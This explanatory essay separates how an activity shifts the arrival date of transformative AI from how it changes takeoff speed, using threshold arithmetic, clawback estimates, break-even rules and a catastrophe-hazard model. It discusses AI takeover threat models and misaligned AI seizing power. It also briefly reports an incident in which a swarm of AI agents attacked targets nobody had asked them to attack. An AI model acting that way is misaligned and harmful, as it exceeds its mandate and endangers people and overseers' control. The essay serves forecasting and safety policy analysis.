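# Arrival date and takeoff speed: how to tell which one an activity changes

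## What arrival date and takeoff speed mean

Forecasters use arrival date and takeoff speed to describe how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. The arrival date is when AI reaches a chosen high level of capability, and takeoff speed is how fast it improves from there. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats the first as the question of when transformative AI might come and the second as the question of what happens once it has. Anyone deciding whether to fund, regulate or join AI work has reason to distinguish them, because the work may change only one or push the two in opposite directions.

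Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth as one sign of such a change.

Developers make AI systems more capable mainly through more compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the chips, data centres and power they use to train and run AI. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give more capability from the same compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) multiplies the two to get "effective compute". A company that doubles its training compute and also finds a method twice as efficient has four times as much effective compute.

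AI now does part of the work of finding those methods. According to Cotra, the evaluation group METR found that capability progress at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and that automation by AI is probably the main reason the faster pace continues. Many forecasters expect a takeoff because of this feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI.

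### Two thresholds, two dates

Measuring how long takeoff lasts requires defining where it begins and ends. The start threshold is the capability level at which takeoff begins, for example AI that fully automates the coding in AI research. The end threshold is the level at which it ends, for example AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The arrival date is the date on which AI reaches the start threshold, and the takeoff period is the time from then until it reaches the end threshold. Since the capability gap between the thresholds is fixed, a shorter period means a faster takeoff.

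Call the arrival date S and the date of the end threshold E. Now suppose that some activity moves S by *a* days and E by *b* days, compared with what would have happened without it, and count a move to a later date as positive. The new takeoff period is

(E + *b*) − (S + *a*) = (E − S) + (*b* − *a*).

The activity's arrival effect is therefore *a*, and its effect on the length of takeoff is *b* − *a*. Takeoff is slower if *b* − *a* is positive and faster if it is negative.

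Suppose, for example, that AI would reach the start threshold on 1 March 2028 and the end threshold on 1 March 2029.

| Activity or event | *a* | *b* | Start threshold | End threshold | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2029 | 365 days |
| Power failure in 2027 | +30 | +30 | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2029 | 365 days |
| Rule that binds only during takeoff | 0 | +30 | 1 March 2028 | 31 March 2029 | 395 days |
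| Method discovered early | −20 | −5 | 10 February 2028 | 24 February 2029 | 380 days |

The power failure stops all AI development for 30 days, after which everyone resumes exactly where they left off, so it delays the whole schedule by a month and changes only the arrival date. The rule comes into force on the day AI reaches the start threshold and delays developers by 30 days after that, so it changes only takeoff. The early discovery brings the start threshold 20 days closer, but most of those days are lost again by the time AI reaches the end threshold, because researchers would have found the method before then anyway. (The days lost again are the clawback.) The discovery therefore makes arrival sooner but takeoff slower, which is easy to miss if you assume "acceleration" must apply to both.

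A uniform change of pace also changes both arrival date and takeoff speed. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and calculated that at this rate takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The end of takeoff is delayed more than the start, so takeoff lasts about a year and a half instead of under a year. The forecast is now out of date, but any steady slowdown that lasts through takeoff would likewise delay both dates and lengthen the time between them.

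Whether early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together is a separate question. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, they do, partly because the same assumptions about automation speed up progress both before and after the start threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, doubted this result because a great deal of compute will have accumulated if arrival comes late, and takeoff could then be extremely fast. Davidson argues that, for a fixed difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival of that AI, because weaker systems did less to help along the way. These are all claims about which futures are likely. They do not determine *a* and *b* for a particular activity, because *a* and *b* compare one future with and without that activity.

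### Competing definitions of takeoff

People used the word "takeoff" before they agreed on how to measure it. According to AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research project, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The 365-day takeoff in the table would be moderate on that scale. Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra calls both terms very slippery in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

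In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. The idea behind the definition is that AI should have a large effect on the world for some years before it has an overwhelming one.

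Davidson expresses the same idea as a ratio, dividing the time the economy takes to double by the time the next doubling takes. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Davidson calculates from historical estimates that the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of about 2 to 3, and that the five since then had ratios below 2. The main advantage of this measure is that it needs no arbitrary start and end, but it is harder to picture than a number of years.

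A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still be abrupt. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output climbs from about 1% to 100% of human output, which together with ordinary growth is enough to double the economy. The case therefore counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though AI grows from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years.

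Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In a 2021 exchange with him, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff, called this phrasing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today; the effects come earlier only in relation to the date at which superintelligence becomes possible. "Sooner" is true if E is fixed, because a longer takeoff then requires an earlier S, but false if S is fixed, because a longer takeoff then makes E later. Christiano's sentence leaves unclear which date is fixed.

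Yudkowsky's other, more fundamental objection is that a measure of output would show nothing until it was too late to matter. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until a sufficiently capable AI kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption keep earlier systems from transforming the economy. Davidson is far less pessimistic but agrees that economic figures lag behind capabilities, so he separates capabilities takeoff (how fast AI improves) from impact takeoff (how fast its effect on the world grows). Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff. Regulation might spread the effects of a burst of capability over decades of gradual adoption, or it might hold back nearly all economic effect until misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) seizes power in one step.

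Davidson prefers to measure takeoff speed by what AI could do in the economy, whether or not people allow it. His measure is the time between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and would take organisations less than a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough compute for AI to replace all the workers who do those tasks.

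The AI Futures Project's milestones start with work inside AI companies. Its Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this more informally as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. For the simulation, the project counts an AI as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

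The stretch from Automated Coder to TED-AI best fits the question of what an activity changes, since most of the disputed activities affect AI research first and the wider economy only later. That stretch also appears to be near. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. The milestones are hard to observe even though they are precisely worded. The project's original method extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but according to the August update, nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

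### How the choice of thresholds changes the answer

Suppose AI would become an Automated Coder on 1 March 2028, a Superhuman AI Researcher on 1 September 2028 and TED-AI on 1 March 2029. A laboratory then finds a better way to train research taste. The finding doesn't improve coding, so the first date doesn't change, but the other two each come 40 days sooner.

If the start threshold is the Automated Coder, *a* is 0 and *b* is −40, so the finding doesn't change the arrival date but makes takeoff 40 days shorter. If the start threshold is instead the Superhuman AI Researcher, *a* and *b* are both −40, so the same finding makes arrival 40 days earlier and has no effect on takeoff.

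Careful writers place the boundary between timelines and takeoff at different points. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts the time up to an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher as "timelines", and starts takeoff only at the latter. Cotra notices a similar inconsistency in public debate, where people who forecast AGI (artificial general intelligence) within a year or two often have a mild version in mind. This makes arrival look early and the takeoff after it look long. So a claim that some activity "only affects timelines" is incomplete until its author names the milestones.

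### What two thresholds leave out

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, would rather drop the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. Larsen considers the concepts unclear and Christiano's test arbitrary, and sees little reason to group together the futures that pass it. Larsen also thinks the terms make it easy to bring in unstated assumptions, such as that in a slow takeoff the public has woken up or making AI safe is easier. Larsen prefers to say that a milestone will happen at a certain date, or that two milestones are a certain time apart, and suggests the automation of coding, of all AI research and of roughly the whole economy as useful milestones.

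Using two fixed thresholds answers most of this objection, because it turns takeoff speed into such a statement. Whether the public pays attention during those 365 days is a separate question that needs its own evidence. But one reply to Larsen was that the old terms, though badly named, describe a real disagreement about whether progress will be smooth or sudden, and that swapping milestone dates makes for shallow forecasting. This reply has some merit, because a year of steady improvement and a year in which nearly everything happens in the last week have the same S, E and length. An activity that turned one into the other would have *a* and *b* of zero.

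Calendar days are also a poor measure of how much people can get done during a takeoff. The post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) can be done during it. If AI tools make researchers a hundred times as effective, a takeoff of a few days could allow more of this work than a longer one without such tools.

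Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, rather than either threshold. This is the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so, and it could come years before the classic milestones. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, but has damaged public debate so badly that no government or developer will take the risk seriously.

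A critic replied that no such date exists in the world itself. In the critic's analogy, asking when a falling ball becomes unstoppable makes sense only for someone who knows how strong their net is. The critic added that influence over AI probably declines gradually. Kokotajlo accepted that the date depends on who is acting and what means they have, and had already allowed for a gradual loss over several years.

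That concession makes the idea more useful for sorting activities, because it ties the date to particular people. Suppose a group will lose its influence in January 2028, two months before the start threshold in the table. The rule that lengthens takeoff by 30 days gives this group no extra time to act. The power failure of 2027 may give it a month, but only if the failure also delays whatever will end the group's influence. If that is an election or a change of management, the group still loses its influence in January and gains no time.

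## Why time before takeoff and time during takeoff are valued differently

A month's delay gives everyone another month to prepare, but what they can do with it depends on when it comes. The post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three things people may want when they ask for slower AI. They may want it to arrive later, or to develop gradually, so that they have longer to act once they can see what it looks like. Or they may want some other development, such as a reliable way to align AI, to come first, in which case the date doesn't matter to them. Delaying arrival achieves the first, lengthening takeoff achieves the second, and either might achieve the third.

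### The case that late days are worth more

In 2023 Paul Christiano guessed that, for technical safety work, an extra day with very powerful AI would be worth about twice as much as an extra day in 2023, and in many cases much more. He expected that once AI systems became risky, far more people would work on the risks, and they could study failures in the laboratory on systems more like the ones that matter. He put the ratio higher for policy, because governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was much better than two a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Three more doublings would make a late day worth eight days in 2023. The ratio matters for activities that trade early days for late ones. If a late day is worth two early ones, losing an early day is worthwhile when it gains more than half a late day.

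The work that AI systems do will make late days more productive but also harder to gain. Christiano thought these two effects cancel, so he did not count that work as another reason to prefer late days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them would have revealed little about alignment. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if developers gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

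Amodei has a stake in the claim about 2023 because his company, Anthropic, was building such models then. His comparison applies only to experiments on models. People can draft laws, train inspectors and work on theory without a powerful model to study.

Nick Bostrom reaches a similar view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He divides the wait for superintelligence into the time until AGI is ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. Before AGI is ready, safety researchers can study only its precursors. Afterwards they can study the real system and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very little after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and in many of his scenarios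 it is better to reach AGI sooner in order to pause there. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But Bostrom assumes the early burst of safety progress, so his conclusions depend on whether that guess is right.

Estimates of the absolute value of a longer takeoff are even scarcer. One comes from a comment on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The commenter thought each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5–1% of the future. If every doubling is worth the same amount, a day added to a one-year interval is worth twice as much as a day added to a two-year one.

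### The case for delaying arrival

Some preparations take longer than takeoff is likely to last. Campaigners for major laws and reforms normally allow six to ten years, according to a comment on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). The commenter cites the law letting Medicare, the American public health insurer, negotiate drug prices, which owed a lot to an eight-year, $100 million campaign. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. If a law has to be in force when takeoff begins, its supporters need the years before the start threshold, because extra months after it come too late.

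Research can also be hard to speed up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two research teams may do the same work, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double the progress. Soares gives an extreme example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of those, but the other 100 are made up of four projects that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away and somebody brings it two years closer, nobody can finish any of the four projects in time, however many people they hire.

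Nobody knows how much alignment work is like this. Even if a lot of it is, early days are not worth more than late ones, because a project that needs 25 years benefits equally from a day added at the beginning or the end. Only the date of the deadline matters. AI researchers that think faster than people might also shorten some of these projects during takeoff, though they could not shorten an election.

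Another reason for haste is the belief that people today would handle superhuman AI better than people in the future would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to a 2023 survey that he did not find arguments for this belief very compelling and was fairly confident that slowing down is good.

### Whether people would use a late warning well

Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it only if people respond when the danger becomes visible. Soares doubts that they will. In early 2021 he advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. COVID-19 had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet by 2022 governments were nowhere near a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. Only a few researchers wanted that work to continue, whereas enormous commercial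 interests favour rapid AI development. In 2023 Soares added that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous AI capabilities were discovered.

Several commenters thought Soares was drawing too broad a conclusion from one case. Governments responded forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the threat of the Y2K computer bug, and the need to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A defender replied that AGI is a harder problem than any of these. Another commenter suggested that a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing, which could gain a couple of years.

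Amodei's change of position in 2026 is some evidence for that last suggestion. One of his two reasons was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. But in September Anthropic committed on its own only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the pace of progress needed agreement from other companies and help from governments.

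The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about governments. In Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Ord argues that people who dismiss an international agreement assume the dangers will stay abstract. If progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems would make those dangers visible. His argument therefore supports a slow takeoff in particular, since people would see little of the danger before a sudden one was over.

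### What waiting costs

Delay also postpones any benefits AI would bring. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. If it kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it at once raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if *x* is below about 97%.

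The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, though he said in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He also notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

Most of the benefits Bostrom describes would come from superintelligence, so their timing depends roughly on when AI reaches the end threshold (*b* in the previous section). A 30-day delay would therefore lead to the same number of deaths whether it came before or during takeoff. Anyone willing to accept 30 days of delay should choose the 30 that improve safety most.

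### When a longer takeoff raises risk

The arguments so far treat extra time during takeoff as a good thing. But a longer takeoff also means living longer with dangerous systems. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both effects in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

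hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is capability, which rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and speed is how much *F* rises per month. The first term, *h*(*F*), is state hazard, the danger of having a system of that capability in the world, and it builds up with each month the system exists. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each unit of capability gained. *S* here is the stock of safety knowledge, not the arrival date. Raising *S* reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and an increase of about 0.69 halves them.

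Suppose takeoff lasts 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.24. The cumulative hazard *H* is 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 30%. If takeoff lasts 24 months instead, the step hazard stays at 0.24 because capability rises by the same amount, but the total state hazard doubles to 0.24, so *H* is 0.48 and the probability rises to 38%. But if safety research during the longer takeoff halves the total hazard, *H* falls to 0.24 and the probability to 21%. The longer takeoff is safer if research removes more than a quarter of its total hazard.

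Gan's own scenario has the same pattern. Cutting capability research from 50% to 7.7% of a laboratory's computing power lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces no knowledge, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the related point about technology in general that once any risky technology exists, stagnation is no longer safe. Some growth usually reduces total risk because it brings solutions sooner and makes people willing to spend more on safety.

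Gan also works out when a month's pause is worth taking, assuming that development then resumes along the same path. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* the safety knowledge gained in the month, and *w* the state hazard of the systems people already have. The pause removes about *m* × *A* of future hazard and adds *w*, so it helps if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*. At the start of Gan's scenario, *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so the pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. By month 15.9 of the 18, when AI is near its most powerful, a pause no longer helps, because the existing systems are already dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

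Gan then tests what would make it better to pause later. In each case below, the laboratory pauses for 12 months and gives the freed computing power to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early safety knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in catastrophe probability if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
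|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times the start | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times the start | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of what people learned earlier has stopped being useful. Amodei in effect makes both claims in his remark about bacteria. The model starts at the Automated Coder, so it doesn't cover the days before takeoff, but the same reasoning applies to them. If lessons from weaker models carried over fully, a day of study in 2023, when models were hardly dangerous, would have protected people throughout takeoff.

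The size of these effects comes from judgment. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start lowers that chance to the project's figure of 40%. The large benefit of a pause is therefore assumed rather than derived. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also tries 25%. Gan also assumes that step hazard depends only on how far capability rises. If a given gain is more dangerous when it happens quickly, a longer takeoff has a further advantage that the model leaves out.

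### Early arrival and fast takeoff

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked which arrival dates offer the best chance of improving the outcome. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" means how much good a piece of work would do in a given future, leaving aside how likely that future is. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

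Two people at Forethought estimated that value separately. Both put it highest for 2035, about 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. They rated 2027 lower mainly because of a greater risk that a handful of people seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence. By these figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they need time to spend large sums well. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends concentrating on 2045. The estimates are fragile, and the two estimators say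 they might have put 2027 first on another day. Even if leverage is high in 2027, that would only justify preparing for an arrival that early, not causing one.

Forethought expects a later arrival to go with a slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, progress will be slow both before and after the start threshold. Second, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. The faster of these feedback loops will probably start first, so an early takeoff would depend mostly on software, the fastest of the three. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which tries to state the strongest case for a view associated with OpenAI, instead argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives early.

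Even if Forethought is right, its claim is also about which futures are likely. It doesn't imply that moving the arrival date would change the speed of takeoff. An arrival in 2045 would suggest that improvements were hard to find, but delaying arrival wouldn't by itself make them harder to find.

Anyone who uses Forethought's analysis to argue for delay therefore has to separate two kinds of advantage. Some come from having more years. Researchers would understand the problem better, and the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, would have more money and people. The movement has grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. A deliberate delay could bring these benefits. Other advantages come from a slower takeoff, such as more warning before each new problem and a longer period with human-level AI workers under human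 control. A delay that moves both thresholds equally brings none of these. China's influence would also grow with the years, and would grow more if the delay held back only American companies.

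## How to sort an activity: counting the days given back later

We can sort an activity by estimating how many days of progress it gains now and how many of those days developers will lose again later. In 2023, Christiano made this estimate for work on language model agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He guessed that if better agents sped AI up by one day, developers would lose about 0.5 days of that gain later, and he found estimates from 0 to 0.9 reasonable.

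Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot to performance, many easy improvements would be left unmade. Investors would pay for those improvements once the incentives grew, so making them early would leave fewer for later. He also counted the work of fitting agents to particular products, which later investors would fund too.

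A figure like 0.5 could come from growth in the research field. Suppose, as a simple model, that each level of AI software takes a fixed amount of research to reach, and that a field of 1,000 researchers gets a method early that saves it one day of work, or 1,000 researcher-days. If the field has grown to 2,000 people by the time AI reaches the start threshold, the larger field could have done that work in half a day. The method therefore brings the threshold only half a day closer, and the clawback is 0.5. In general, the clawback is 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the factor by which research effort has grown, so it is 0 if the field doesn't grow and 0.9 if it grows tenfold.

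### Why the average is zero

Clawback can also be negative, meaning that a day gained now leads to further gains later. Christiano pointed out that clawback must average zero across all inputs to AI progress. If every input ran one day ahead of schedule, AI would reach every later milestone exactly one day sooner, so if some inputs have positive clawback, others must have negative clawback.

In the field of 1,000 researchers, moving everything forward by a day means making one day's discoveries early and having the field grow a day ahead of schedule. The early discoveries bring the start threshold half a day closer. The earlier growth brings it closer by the other half day, although it makes almost no difference at first because a field grows very little in one day.

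Christiano expected clawback to be above zero for neglected inputs, since they have more room to expand later, and below zero for heavily funded ones. He thought all software progress was probably above zero, and improvements in compute quantity and quality were well below. He gave no figure for compute, but if software supplied half of today's progress and had a clawback of 0.4, the other inputs would have to average −0.4. A negative figure for compute is plausible because a chip factory that opens early keeps producing chips for years, and AI systems that do research need chips to run on.

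### The break-even rule

Let *v*₁ be the value of an early day and *v*₂ the value of a day during takeoff. If an activity speeds AI up by one day now and *c* days come back during takeoff, people lose *v*₁ and gain *c* × *v*₂. They break even when

*c* = *v*₁ / *v*₂.

Christiano guessed that late days are worth twice as much as early ones, which puts the break-even clawback at 0.5. His central estimate of the clawback for agents is also 0.5, so by his numbers the trade is neutral. The rule is a general form of a calculation he did himself, in years rather than days.

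The table gives the net value of speeding AI up by one day, measured in early days.

| Value of a late day | Clawback 0 | Clawback 0.5 | Clawback 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an early day | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Twice an early day | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Four times an early day | −1 | +1 | +2.6 |

A modest change to either guess is enough to make the trade good or bad. Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents and said he would hesitate to do it deliberately as a way to improve safety.

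He also thought faster AI progress was probably good until around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and probably harmful afterwards, though less harmful than it looks. He imagined humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. AI would then already have been using a much larger share of the world's computing hardware, so developers would have found it harder to scale up further, which he thought would have reduced risk. By 2023 he was less sure about acceleration, because people were putting much more effort into understanding and adapting to the AI they had, which made the lost time more valuable.

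### Where the days come back

The break-even rule assumes that the returned days fall within the takeoff period. Christiano used "later" more loosely, to mean the time when AI systems are very powerful and the danger is close. That could include the last months or years before the start threshold, but only days returned after the threshold make takeoff longer.

Each row below begins with an activity that gains one day now. As before, *a* is the change in the arrival date and *b* is the change in the date of the end threshold.

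| What happens later | *a* | *b* | Change in takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day comes back during takeoff | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 days |
| Half a day comes back before the start threshold | −0.5 | −0.5 | None |
| Clawback is −0.5, and the extra gain comes during takeoff | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 days |

If the half day comes back before the start threshold, the activity has only moved arrival half a day earlier. People may still benefit if the returned time falls in the last year before takeoff, when they can use it better than they could have used the time they lost, but takeoff is no slower.

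Days can also come back partly before the threshold and partly after it. If *c*₁ days return before and *c*₂ after, people lose 1 − *c*₁ early days and gain *c*₂ late ones. Suppose late days are worth twice as much as early ones. If all of Christiano's 0.5 days return after the threshold, the trade is neutral. If they are split evenly, people lose 0.75 early days and gain late days worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 early days, for a net loss of a quarter of an early day. An estimate of total clawback is not enough to settle whether an activity is worthwhile.

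### Five questions to ask of any activity

Is the input neglected or already heavily funded? Once people notice a neglected input, they can expand it quickly, so their work soon overtakes an early gain. Chips are heavily funded, and their supply is hard to expand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that longer waits for new computing capacity will slow its growth, and notes that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from funding an enormous expansion all at once.

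The counterfactual test compares an activity with what would have happened without it, including whether and when others would have done the same thing. This can be hard to establish even in hindsight. According to Christiano, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, says instead that the method took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. The two accounts are compatible, because several people can have an idea years before developers make much use of it. Clawback depends on when developers would have used it.

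"Others will do it anyway" is also a risky excuse when several companies rely on it at once. One commenter on Christiano's argument warned that every major lab might build a dangerous system only because it expected the others to.

An activity's clawback depends on whether it uses up a fixed stock of easy gains or raises a growth rate. Christiano's example is AI companies buying every available chip today. They could train larger models next year, but the next increase would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that would require new factories. Buying chips therefore uses up a stock, while building factories raises a growth rate, so purchases can have a positive clawback even if compute production has a negative one.

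One test is whether the activity's effect grows as AI labour or chips increase. A tool that saves programmers time matters less once AI writes all the code. One developer of the AI Futures Model said that extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most fifteenfold in that model, because researchers still need chips for their experiments. Anything that eases the shortage of chips, such as making more of them or running experiments that need fewer, becomes more valuable during takeoff and so tends to shorten it.

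If an activity acts only after the start threshold, *a* is zero and the whole effect is on takeoff. One illustrative rule in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) starts when companies reach an Automated Coder. They must then use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Such a rule could still affect the arrival date if investors saw it coming and spent less beforehand. AI Futures Project also notes that most of the time gained from a fixed limit on compute comes at relatively low capability levels, whereas the group would prefer to gain time near the end.

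The table applies all five questions to two ways of getting chips earlier.

| Question | A company buys existing chips in January instead of July | A company pays for a new chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected or heavily funded? | Heavily funded | Heavily funded and slow to expand |
| Would others have done it anyway? | The company itself would, in July; until then other buyers have fewer chips | Perhaps, but possibly years later |
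| Stock or growth rate? | Uses up a limited supply | Raises the rate of supply |
| Does the effect grow with AI labour or chips? | Only while the company has more chips than it otherwise would | Yes, because more AI researchers can run |
| Only after the start threshold? | No | Yes, if the factory opens after it |
| Likely result | Slightly earlier arrival, little change in takeoff | Faster takeoff, and earlier arrival only if the factory opens in time |

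The January purchase stops adding to the company's lead in July, and the lead then shrinks as research effort grows. The purchase's total effect might be close to zero if the other buyers would have used the chips equally well. The factory could have almost no effect on the arrival date and still shorten takeoff.

A general rise in spending is harder to sort. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff begins when that sum reaches a fixed level. Developers who reach that level by spending more therefore have less advanced software, which leaves more improvements for AIs doing research to find quickly. Their larger computers also let them run more of these AIs. When spending grows three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff roughly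 doubles. These figures are illustrative and measure peak speed, not how long takeoff lasts. If spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, raising it sooner doesn't change takeoff speed in the model.

A commenter replied that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, so companies that increase their spending quickly leave less time for unused chips to accumulate. That would make takeoff slower. Which effect is larger depends on how much unused hardware and how many undiscovered software improvements would remain at the start threshold.

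### Testing an activity in a takeoff model

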